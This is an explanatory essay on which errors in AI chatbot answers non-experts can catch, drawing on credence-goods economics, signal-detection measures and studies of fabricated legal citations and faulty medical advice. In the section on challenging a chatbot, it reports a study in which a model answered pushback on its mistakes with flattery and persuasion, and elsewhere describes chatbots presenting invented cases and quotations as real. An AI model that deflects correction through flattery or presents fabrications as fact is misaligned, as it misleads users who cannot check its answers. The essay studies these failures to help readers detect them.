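# Which errors in AI answers non-experts can catch, and which they cannot

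## What it takes to notice an error in an AI answer

AI chatbots are a common source of advice on illness, law, mathematics, software and household repairs. Many of the people who ask have no training in the subject, and often nobody else reads the reply before they act on it. In those cases, whether a mistake does harm depends on whether the person who asked notices it. A non-expert, or lay reader, is someone without training in the subject of the answer, whatever else they know.

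Suppose the air conditioning in a woman's car blows warm air, and she asks a chatbot why. It answers that the compressor, the pump that drives the cooling system, has failed and needs replacing. In fact, the system has only lost some of its refrigerant, the fluid that carries the heat away, and a refill would cost much less than a new compressor. But the reply is fluent and uses the right vocabulary, and compressors do sometimes fail.

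### Knowing better, looking it up, trying it out

A user may notice an error because she already knows the subject, as when a driver asks about car trouble she has had before. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025), in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, interviewed 25 ChatGPT users during 2024, and most said they could generally tell a right answer from a wrong one, especially on familiar subjects. Others said they looked things up, and one relied on a feeling that the wording was odd. Because people can't report errors they never noticed, the interviews show how users say they catch mistakes, but not how many they miss.

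Knowledge of this sort comes in degrees. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply it to new questions, and he grants that the threshold is vague. *What Do Experts Know* gives the example of students who have taken one chemistry course. Not all of them are chemistry experts, but a definition that excludes them may have to require something like the 99.99th percentile of true belief. Whether a reader can catch an error depends less on this threshold than on whether they know the particular thing the answer gets wrong. Expertise is also specific to a subject, so a surgeon reading an answer about contract law is a non-expert, as is a bridge engineer reading one about a car that runs hot.

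A reader who does not know whether a claim is true can look it up, for example in an owner's manual or on a site she trusts. How well this works depends on what she checks it against. The experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging answers that an AI tool had extracted from documents: the full source text, a few retrieved passages from it, and an explanation written by a large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot. With the retrieved passages, people judged about as well as with the full text, and they took less time. The explanations were also quick to use, but they gave participants nothing outside the model to compare an answer with, and participants who relied on them were less likely to detect errors.

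The people in that experiment already had the source at hand, but the car owner has to find one and recognise the passage that settles her question. Participants in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* (2024), a public-health study, complained that their habit of checking the author and the reference no longer worked on chatbot answers. One said that with Google, at least, the source was there to verify. Many chatbots now attach links, which helps readers who open them.

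The remaining way to notice an error is to try the advice. Had the chatbot told her to press the recirculation button, the air would have stayed warm and she would have noticed the error within a minute. Goldman uses cars and air conditioners to show that people who could never have named the right repair can watch someone carry it out and see that the machine runs again. He adds that the system should recover faster than untreated systems do. A cold that clears up a week after a dose of herbal tea does not meet this condition, since colds clear up anyway and the patient cannot see how quickly she would have recovered without the tea. With a drug dose or a deadline for filing a lawsuit, the result may come too late to be a useful test.

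The compressor example shows another way a trial can mislead. Suppose she follows the advice, and a garage fits a new compressor and refills the system with refrigerant as part of the job. The air runs cold, so she concludes that the chatbot was right and will probably trust it more next time, even if the system only needed refrigerant.

### Credence goods

Economists call purchases of this kind credence goods, because the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older classification by Phillip Nelson that separated goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which the buyer can inspect beforehand, and wine as an example of an experience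 good, which the buyer can judge after drinking it. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classical examples of credence goods.

Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, write that a customer can usually tell afterwards whether a service was sufficient to solve the problem, but not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, imagine a mechanic replacing a motor that needs only an adjustment. The car runs, and the owner doesn't notice the difference. They also discuss the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk. The part proves that the mechanic did the work, but only an owner who can recognise a defect in it can tell from it whether the car needed the work.

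Knowledge seems to change what treatment people get. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in more than their knowledge of surgery, so the gap is only suggestive. Still, they reasonably conclude that a customer who can make the diagnosis himself may face no credence problem. An error in an AI answer can likewise be obvious to a reader who knows the subject, even though other readers have to take the answer on trust.

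Most of this literature is about fraud. In Darby and Karni's account, the seller both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair, and so profits from recommending more work than is needed. A chatbot usually has no repair to sell and so lacks that motive, but its users still can't judge the advice, and they can miss an honest mistake as easily as a lie. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can reliably check AI systems more capable than themselves, is largely an attempt to deal with answers that people can't judge unaided.

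### Judging the source when the answer is out of reach

A reader who cannot test an answer may still be able to judge its source. Goldman examined this for human experts, in the case where two of them contradict each other and a novice has to choose. The question goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thought the philosopher John Hardwig went too far in holding that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind.

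He starts by distinguishing two kinds of statement. An *esoteric* statement belongs to the specialism, and a novice cannot establish from his own knowledge whether it is true, as he may be able to with an *exoteric* one. A car owner can phone a garage to check that a compressor costs more than a refill, so that claim is exoteric. The claim that her compressor has failed is esoteric. She understands it but cannot assess it, and such a claim may be more dangerous than one full of jargon, which would at least make her wary. Participants in the public-health study similarly worried that well-organised, confident answers leave people with an illusion of knowing. Even a novice who accepted every premise would be badly placed to judge whether the premises support the conclusion.

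An esoteric statement, one that only experts can check, can also become one that anyone can check. In 2000, it took expertise to judge whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone standing in the street there will know.

For claims that non-experts cannot check themselves, Goldman lists five kinds of indirect evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, what credentials or ratings they hold, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before. Each kind of evidence is rather different when the expert is a chatbot.

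When two specialists debate, one may answer every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman counts this as a fair though inconclusive sign that the first knows more. The car owner has one answer and no opposing expert, so she can judge only the answer's manner. Goldman distrusts manner because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses are quick and smooth whether or not they know the subject. This warning applies even more to chatbots, whose wrong answers are generally as polished as their right ones. People still rely on polish. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users verify legal advice from AI and found that some acted on it solely because of its lawyer-like form and emotional reassurance. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that even people assigned to evaluate chatbot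 answers relied more on surface cues as the material grew denser, and failed to catch well-formed wrong answers.

Agreement is a better guide, on one condition. A minority of the Reddit users compared the answers of several AI models, and some put the advice before a community of other users before acting. Goldman shows with a little probability theory when such a second opinion is worth having. Let H be the claim, X the event that the first source asserts it, and Y the event that the second source does. Hearing both multiplies the odds in favour of H by

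P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H).

Suppose the first source asserts the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The first fraction is then 4, and a reader who began at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. If the second source is just as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second fraction is 1 and the confidence stays at 80 per cent, even if the second source follows the first only some of the time. If an equally reliable source instead reached the same view independently, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and the reader should be about 94 per cent confident.

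Goldman's example of a worthless second opinion is a disciple who believes whatever his guru believes. Asking the same chatbot the same question again comes close to this. Two chatbots from different companies are more independent, but they have learned from overlapping bodies of text, so a misconception common in that text may well turn up in both. A lay reader can hardly tell how much overlap there is. Goldman acknowledges the same problem with human specialists, who often share teachers and sources, and concludes that a novice frequently has no good reason to side with the larger group.

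Checking credentials and interests helps less with chatbots than with human experts. A diploma certifies that other experts have examined a person. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its scores on published tests, which cover the test questions but not the air conditioning of a particular car. Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for. A reader can easily find out which company runs a chatbot, but has almost no way to tell whether the company's interests affected a given answer.

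That leaves the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. A novice who can't judge a prediction or a repair when the expert offers it can see afterwards whether it worked. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can keep a similar record of its answers. But the record will include only questions whose answers eventually became clear, and the chatbot may do worse on the others. It may also include false successes, like the new compressor. Even a complete and accurate record wouldn't show which new answers are wrong. Knowing that a source is right nine times out of ten is a good reason to trust it, but it doesn't help the user identify the one answer in ten that is wrong.

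### Counting the errors that people catch

Researchers need two numbers to measure how well people notice wrong answers. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong answers that a checker recognises as wrong. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the checker judges to be wrong. Suppose someone checks 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. If she catches 4 of the wrong answers and judges 9 of the 90 correct ones to be wrong, her catch rate is 40 per cent and her false alarm rate is 10 per cent.

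She correctly judges 4 wrong answers and 81 right ones, 85 in all. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it is correct on 90, so his overall accuracy is higher even though he catches no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well someone catches errors, especially when wrong answers are rare.

The catch rate alone misleads in the opposite direction, since anyone can reach 100 per cent by doubting every answer. What researchers want is a measure of how well a checker tells wrong answers from right ones, whatever her general readiness to doubt. The usual one is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

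d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate).

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of one half gives 0, and smaller shares give negative numbers. For this checker, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. A checker who doubts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

Now let a more suspicious person with practically the same sensitivity read the same 100 answers.

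| Checker | Wrong answers caught (of 10) | Right answers doubted (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 | not defined |
| Checker in the example | 4 | 9 | 85 | 1.03 |
| More suspicious checker | 7 | 28 | 69 | 1.02 |

The suspicious checker catches nearly twice as many errors as the first but has far fewer correct verdicts, although the two are equally good at telling wrong from right. (The formula gives no value for a person who accepts everything, because both z-scores are minus infinity.) Which of them does better in practice depends on the consequences of their mistakes. A needless doubt may take ten minutes with the owner's manual to settle, while a missed error can ruin a compressor or, in medicine, do much more harm. The catch rates that researchers have measured for medical advice therefore mean little without the false alarm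 rates.

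## Errors that a careful reader can catch without subject knowledge

Anyone can catch some wrong answers by reading carefully or looking something up. An answer that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, and a court case that never took place cannot support a claim. Correct answers seldom have these faults, so a reader who looks for them will catch more errors without doubting many more correct answers.

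### Absurd advice, contradictions and sums

In February 2025, the AI-written summary above Google's search results presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025) uses the episode in *New sources of inaccuracy?* to show how a confident falsehood can arise without anyone meaning to deceive. A reader can doubt the story without knowing any engineering. But readers using general knowledge can catch only the errors that sound strange, and some true statements sound strange too. A reader who judges by plausibility may wrongly doubt that an octopus has three hearts, and could easily miss wrong advice that sounds sensible.

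A careful reader can catch contradictions and arithmetic errors without knowing the subject. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get his deposit back. The reply gives the landlord 30 days to return it, then tells the tenant to sue on day 22 because the deadline has passed. Even if he knows no housing law, he can be certain that at least one of these statements is wrong. He can't tell which, and both may be. The reply also subtracts $150 for cleaning and $85 for a broken blind from the $1,200 deposit and gets $985 instead of $965. He can correct the subtraction, but he still won't know whether the landlord may charge for the cleaning.

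He could also ask the question again in a new conversation. If the second reply gives the landlord 14 days, at least one reply is wrong, unless he described his situation differently. Asking again works best for catching invented details, because the model may well make up something different each time. Matching replies are only weak evidence that the answer is right, because they come from the same model and so aren't independent.

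Researchers have used disagreement between answers as a test on a larger scale. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues published a dataset in which language models stated the main holding of a court case, the point of law that the court decided. They labelled the statements by whether two of a model's outputs agreed, without looking up the cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared 300 of these statements with the rulings, corrected the labels where necessary and could confirm only 42 as sound.

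Challenging a chatbot in the same conversation is a poorer test of its answer than asking again in a new one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The harder they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. In other conversations, a chatbot apologises at once and then makes another mistake. Neither response helps a user much in judging whether the first answer was right.

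### How to check a reference

When an answer names a source, the reader can check the answer against text the chatbot did not write. The reader can find out whether the source exists, then whether it contains the quotation, and then whether it supports the claim.

A reader can check whether a source exists by searching for it outside the chatbot, on a journal's website or in a library catalogue. For American court decisions, she can use CourtListener, a free collection run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. She should compare every part of the reference, because an invented one can contain real parts. Liu and colleagues give the example of a case cited as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348, where the numbers refer to a volume and page in a printed series of rulings. The ruling on that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*, so a reader who searched only for the numbers would find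 a real case and might stop there.

Failing to find a source is weaker evidence that it is fake than finding it is that it exists. Liu and colleagues note that establishing that a case does not exist can take significant time, and that people without a lawyer usually have no subscription to commercial legal databases. Someone who searches a single free site may therefore doubt a real case that the site lacks.

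Checking a quotation takes less judgement. The reader searches the document for a few consecutive words from the quotation. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real legal briefs for their tests, in one case changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The altered sentence means the same, so someone reading for sense would probably miss the change, but a text search finds no match. A few words work better than a whole sentence, because lawyers put a changed capital letter in square brackets, which can make a search for the full sentence fail even when the quotation is genuine.

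Sometimes anyone can see that a source does not support the claim. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* (2026) reports on a retracted study of China's space industry whose references included a Chinese government policy document on eye health. More often the source is about the right subject. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking AI legal research tools whether Missouri would recognise temporary insanity as a defence. Such a tool might reply that the courts are split and that one court will recognise it under certain conditions, then cite a case that does not say that.

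A lay reader could catch this error if the ruling never mentioned insanity. But if the ruling discussed insanity for ten pages, she would have to know which passages state the court's decision, which repeat one side's argument, and whether a later court has overruled the decision. Some of the public defenders found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations harder to detect than obvious citation errors, even with their legal training.

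A test of automated checking by Liu and colleagues partly fits this division between access and knowledge. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 model search access to legal databases and asked it to find the planted errors. It caught 95 per cent of the altered quotations but 83 per cent of the misrepresented rulings. It did worst on wrong page numbers, catching only 53 per cent, although comparing two page numbers takes no legal knowledge. The researchers attributed some of the failures to a lack of freely available data on citations and page numbers.

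Answers from AI research tools built on legal databases still need these checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such tools hallucinating, or producing false content, at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. If a tool cites a real case for a point the case does not support, a reader who checks only that the case exists will miss the error.

### Invented cases in court

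Court filings provide the best-documented examples of AI users failing to catch fabrications, which are invented items such as cases, papers or quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited at least six decisions that did not exist. They had used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

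The two lawyers made the mistake of asking ChatGPT to check its own work. A lawyer in Louisiana did something similar in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). After a law clerk found fabricated quotations in his first draft, which the chatbot Claude had written, the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

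Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports a total of 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

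Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on 12 October 2026 and found 1,492 from the United States. Of these, 885 (about 59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (about 39 per cent) involved lawyers. The proportions were similar in October 2025, when Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, used the database for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found 160 cases with self-represented people and 114 with lawyers or paralegals.

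Self-represented people have a harder time than lawyers checking whether a case is real. They lack the commercial databases, and courts quoted by Liu and colleagues have observed that they often don't know AI can make up a case. A person who has never heard of the problem has little reason to look up a case that has a plausible name, a court and a date. Still, self-represented people do not necessarily miss more invented cases than lawyers do. Nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI, so the counts can't be turned into catch rates.

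The consequences can be serious for people who represent themselves in court. In one of Charlotin's earliest entries, from June 2023, a county court in Maine dismissed such a person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's legal costs. Charlotin recorded two fabricated cases in that person's filings.

Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors. Fabricated citations made up 53 per cent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 per cent, and false quotations 20 per cent. Searching for the case or the quotation would have exposed nearly three quarters of the errors, and most of those searches require no legal training.

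Charlotin's database has no column for who noticed the error. Pfefferkorn, who read the rulings in her 114 cases, writes that opposing lawyers, the courts themselves or both found the errors, but she doesn't give a count for each. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two cases in which opposing lawyers noticed the errors first. In one, a trademark dispute, they found 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations. When the court asked the lawyer responsible about these, he cited more false cases in his reply.

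The people who made these discoveries had legal training, database access and a reason to attack the document. A person reading a chatbot's answer at home has none of these advantages. Even professionals sometimes miss invented cases. Reason's *AI in Court* reports that a California appeals court upheld an order that cited invented cases, which one side's lawyer had introduced and the other side's lawyer had not spotted.

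### The errors missing from the count

An invented case enters Charlotin's database only if the person who filed the document missed it and an opponent or a judge then caught it. The database therefore leaves out fakes that litigants deleted from their drafts and fakes that nobody caught. The 376 cases that Charlotin logged for the third quarter of 2026 could have come from users who caught nine in ten fabrications before filing, or from users who caught one in ten.

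The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy also notes, in *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), that judges do not mention every fake citation that comes to light. It adds that most American rulings come from state trial courts, whose rulings generally do not appear in the legal databases where Charlotin and others could easily find them.

The gaps probably distort the proportions as well as the total. An opponent who can't find a cited case can simply tell the judge so. To show that the other side has misread a real case, the opponent has to read and understand it and then argue the point, and the judge may still treat the misreading as an ordinary disagreement between lawyers. So misrepresentations probably account for more than 26 per cent of all the errors that people file.

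### Whether fabrications are becoming rarer

Liu and colleagues tested eight successive default models from the free version of ChatGPT. They gave each model the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and looked up the more than 8,000 cases the models cited. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25 per cent for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

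A low rate per citation can still leave a document unreliable. If each citation has the same chance *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, a document with *n* citations contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one of ten citations is wrong is about 94 per cent at the GPT-3.5 error rate, 12 per cent at the best GPT-4o rate and 49 per cent at the GPT-5.1 rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would make these figures somewhat too high. Liu and colleagues found that newer models also put more citations into each document and draw on less familiar cases, so there is more to check and each check is harder.

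More recent evidence suggests a steeper decline, at least for academic references. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis, reported in *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models never or almost never cited nonexistent academic sources. The researchers described their work in a blog post that had not been peer reviewed.

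The number of fabricated references in published work has grown. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone. Korea JoongAng Daily reports a Columbia University study of biomedical papers, which found that one paper in 277 contained fabricated references in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia, told reporters that the likely reason was the wider use of language models, including older ones. Even if models invent references less often, the number published can rise if many more people write with AI and don't check its output.

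The number of court cases involving AI hallucinations may now be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, also reports the decline and Charlotin's warning of risks in litigation beyond hallucinations.

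If AI tools fabricated less, a lay reader could catch a smaller share of their errors. Under LawDistrict's proportions, a reader who looks up every case and searches for every quotation, but can't judge what a ruling means, could catch about 73 errors in 100. If fabricated citations fell by nine tenths and the other kinds stayed as common as before, she would meet far fewer errors but could catch only about half of them. The rest would be misrepresentations of real cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds another kind of mistake that looking things up may not expose, an argument that subtly hurts the client. Every case it cites may be real and every quotation exact.

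## Wrong facts and omissions in medical and legal advice

The instructions on a British packet of paracetamol allow adults one or two 500 mg tablets at a time, with at least four hours between doses and no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. Suppose a man with toothache asks a chatbot how much he can take, and it replies that he can take two tablets, then two more after at least four hours. This agrees with the packet but leaves out the daily limit, so if the pain keeps him awake, he could take twelve tablets in a day while following it.

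Looking up each statement in a reply is a good way to catch an invented court case, but it helps little here because both statements are true. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a complete answer would contain or find one to compare it with. The man would do better to read the whole leaflet in the packet, which gives the limit even if he didn't think to ask about one.

Readers can check a wrong fact in a reply, but it looks like the correct facts around it. For example, someone injured in an accident generally has one year to sue in Tennessee and six in Maine. If a chatbot gives an injured woman in Tennessee the Maine deadline, she could catch the error by asking which state the deadline comes from. But if she assumes the same deadline applies everywhere, she has no reason to ask, and she may discover the mistake only after her year has passed.

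A lay reader is unlikely to recognise a bad answer from the chatbot's tone. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which researchers put 250 health questions to five popular chatbots in February 2025. They judged half of the answers problematic, meaning that the answer could plausibly lead a lay reader to ineffective treatment or to harm. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two questions. The researchers had written the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so people with everyday questions probably get a smaller share of problematic answers.

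Polished writing can mislead trained readers too, at least at first. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), AI models wrote judgments for the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Board of Appeal. The models cited nonexistent statutes and applied real ones to unrelated points, but the exam jury's first impression was still that the judgments were formally correct.

### How often people doubt wrong medical replies

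Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, measured how often people doubt medical replies from a chatbot. In August 2025 they recruited 115 people online, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, and showed each person 15 short exchanges. For each of five complaints, the chatbot gave two right replies and one wrong one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how accurate the advice seemed, how confident the chatbot sounded, how likely they were to follow the advice and how likely they were to seek a second opinion.

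In the table, participants are counted as doubting a reply if they disagreed that it was accurate. The third column gives the average for the two correct replies to each complaint, and the last column gives the sensitivity calculated from the two percentages.

| Complaint | Doubted the wrong reply | Doubted the right replies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 12.6% | 0.9 |
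| Chest pain | 41.7% | 7.8% | 1.2 |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 23.5% | 1.3 |
| Rash | 58.3% | 11.7% | 1.4 |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 1.9 |

Across all five complaints, participants doubted about 58 per cent of the wrong replies and 14 per cent of the right ones. For the group as a whole, this gives

d′ = z(0.579) − z(0.136) = 0.20 + 1.10 = 1.3.

These participants could tell wrong replies from right ones fairly well, but they still accepted 23 per cent of the wrong replies as accurate and were neutral about another 19 per cent. If neutral ratings count as doubt, the catch rate rises to 77 per cent and the false alarm rate to 25 per cent, but d′ rises only to about 1.4.

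Participants caught errors much more often in advice about a feverish child than in advice about chest pain, but they also doubted correct advice about the child three times as often. They seem to have been more suspicious of any advice about a sick child, and only slightly better at telling good advice from bad.

The wording of two of the wrong replies may help explain the difference between the first and last rows of the table. In the heartburn exchange, the chatbot recommended ignoring the symptom and added that "Heartburn is never dangerous." A reader can doubt that without any medical knowledge because "never" is such a strong claim. For the headache, the chatbot suggested it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Many headaches do have such causes, so to doubt this reply a reader would have to know that a headache with disturbed vision can signal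 something more serious.

Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people more easily detect false reassurance about chest pain and childhood fever because they know both can be dangerous. Their figures don't support this for chest pain, where participants doubted the wrong reply as rarely as the one about headaches. The chest pain and headache replies were also the only wrong ones with tentative wording, so it is impossible to tell whether the subject or the phrasing made people less suspicious.

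Participants rated all ten right replies as sounding more confident than any of the five wrong ones, whether the wording was firm or tentative. This may be because people who doubted a reply's content then heard its tone as less sure. If so, their impression of a chatbot's confidence comes partly from their judgement of the reply, so it can't help them much in making that judgement.

Some of the replies included a disclaimer, such as a note that the chatbot could not replace a doctor. Depending on the reply, about half to nearly nine tenths of participants would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, and about two fifths to nearly nine tenths when there wasn't. These figures give little reason to rely on disclaimers, but they don't show that disclaimers never work, because the disclaimers differed in wording and came with different complaints.

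The study has several limitations. Denecke and Gabarron decided themselves which replies were accurate, and no clinician checked their labels. Everyone read the replies in the same order, so participants may have become better at spotting bad advice, or more tired, as they went along. The researchers didn't ask about education or occupation, so some participants may have had medical training. They also asked about accuracy after every reply, which probably made participants more suspicious than someone reading a single reply at home. Five wrong replies are too few to establish which complaints are hardest to judge.

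### Answers that doctors judged inaccurate

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four doctors marked each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. An answer counted as high-accuracy if no doctor marked it inaccurate and at least two marked it accurate. By this standard, 44 per cent of the AI answers were of low accuracy.

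In the experiment most relevant to catching errors, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. They considered 95 per cent of the AI answers that doctors had rated high in accuracy valid, along with 87 per cent of those rated low and 81 per cent of the doctors' own answers. Their ability to tell the high-accuracy AI answers from the low-accuracy ones was therefore weak (d′ of about 0.5). They were also about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice as the high-accuracy advice.

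In one exchange printed in the paper, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI answered that it might, though this was "not guaranteed". The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. To someone who doesn't know this, the AI answer may well seem more careful because it is hedged.

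A d′ of 0.5 may understate the participants' ability to spot errors. The doctors considered some of the low-accuracy answers only doubtful, so a reader who accepted one did not necessarily miss an error. The four doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers, which may have made them too harsh on some. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other doctors to rate AI and human answers without naming the source, the accuracy ratings did not differ significantly, while doctors who knew the source rated the AI answers lower.

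Participants in the study rated only the high-accuracy AI answers significantly above the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy ones about the same as the doctors', which gives little reason to hope that patients will notice bad advice. Later writers have sometimes overstated this result. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, summarise the study as finding that patients often trust AI recommendations more than those of clinicians, even when the AI is demonstrably wrong.

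The catch rates in the two studies, 58 and 13 per cent, are far apart. Denecke and Gabarron asked an AI tool to write wrong replies, and some were crudely wrong. The GPT-3 errors in the other study were unintended, as chatbot errors are in ordinary use. The lower figure may therefore be closer to the catch rate in practice, although GPT-3 was much weaker than the models people use today.

### What medical training adds

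If knowledge helps people catch errors, doctors with more experience should catch more of them. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) provides some weak evidence on this. The researchers took 70 questions that doctors had sent to Hannover Medical School's drug information service in 2023, put them to the free version of ChatGPT, and gave the service's answers and ChatGPT's to three raters. The raters had one, four and 23 years of professional experience, and the most experienced was a specialist in clinical pharmacology.

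| Rater's experience | ChatGPT answers with a factual error, according to the rater (of 70) | Physicians' answers with a factual error, according to the rater (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 4 |
| 4 years | 23 | 5 |
| 23 years | 39 | 12 |

The specialist reported the most errors in both sets, as Krichevsky and colleagues had expected, but the rater with four years' experience reported fewer in ChatGPT's answers than the rater with one year. There was only one rater at each level, so the differences may be due to the individuals more than to their experience. The study also didn't establish which of the reported errors were real. The raters agreed poorly about which answers contained mistakes, and they could tell which answers were ChatGPT's in almost every case, although nobody had told them. All three were doctors, so the study can't show what a patient would have noticed.

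The study is more useful for its examples of errors. Two investigators who were not raters picked out the three mistakes they considered most serious in each set. ChatGPT described tazobactam, a drug that doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a form of insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended the wrong blood test for monitoring a class of blood thinners. A patient could find out that Actrapid is insulin by looking it up. To catch the mistake about the blood test, a patient on those blood thinners would have to know that the test is meant for older ones and gives doctors little information about the kind he takes.

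The three worst mistakes in the physicians' answers were all omissions. One answer failed to warn that ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure, can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the patient also takes potassium. Doctors at a university hospital left this out when answering other doctors, even though a senior physician had to approve every reply. A patient on ramipril who asked a chatbot about potassium tablets for cramp could get a reply with the same omission and would have little chance of noticing it. The leaflet for his blood pressure drug has the warning, but he might not think to check it for a question about cramp.

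### When the question leaves something out

A chatbot may also omit something because the user did not mention a relevant fact. A doctor can ask how suddenly a headache came on or where the patient has been travelling before she answers. People who type their own description of their symptoms have to guess which details matter, and they may leave out ones that would have changed the advice.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) worked with doctors to write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. They asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in one of the scenarios and decide what was wrong and what to do about it. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever source they liked.

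Given the medical scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than the control group. The models' advice could change dramatically if the user wrote that a headache had developed "suddenly", or that a patient had returned from Saudi Arabia. The chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations in the same reply, and participants struggled to tell them apart.

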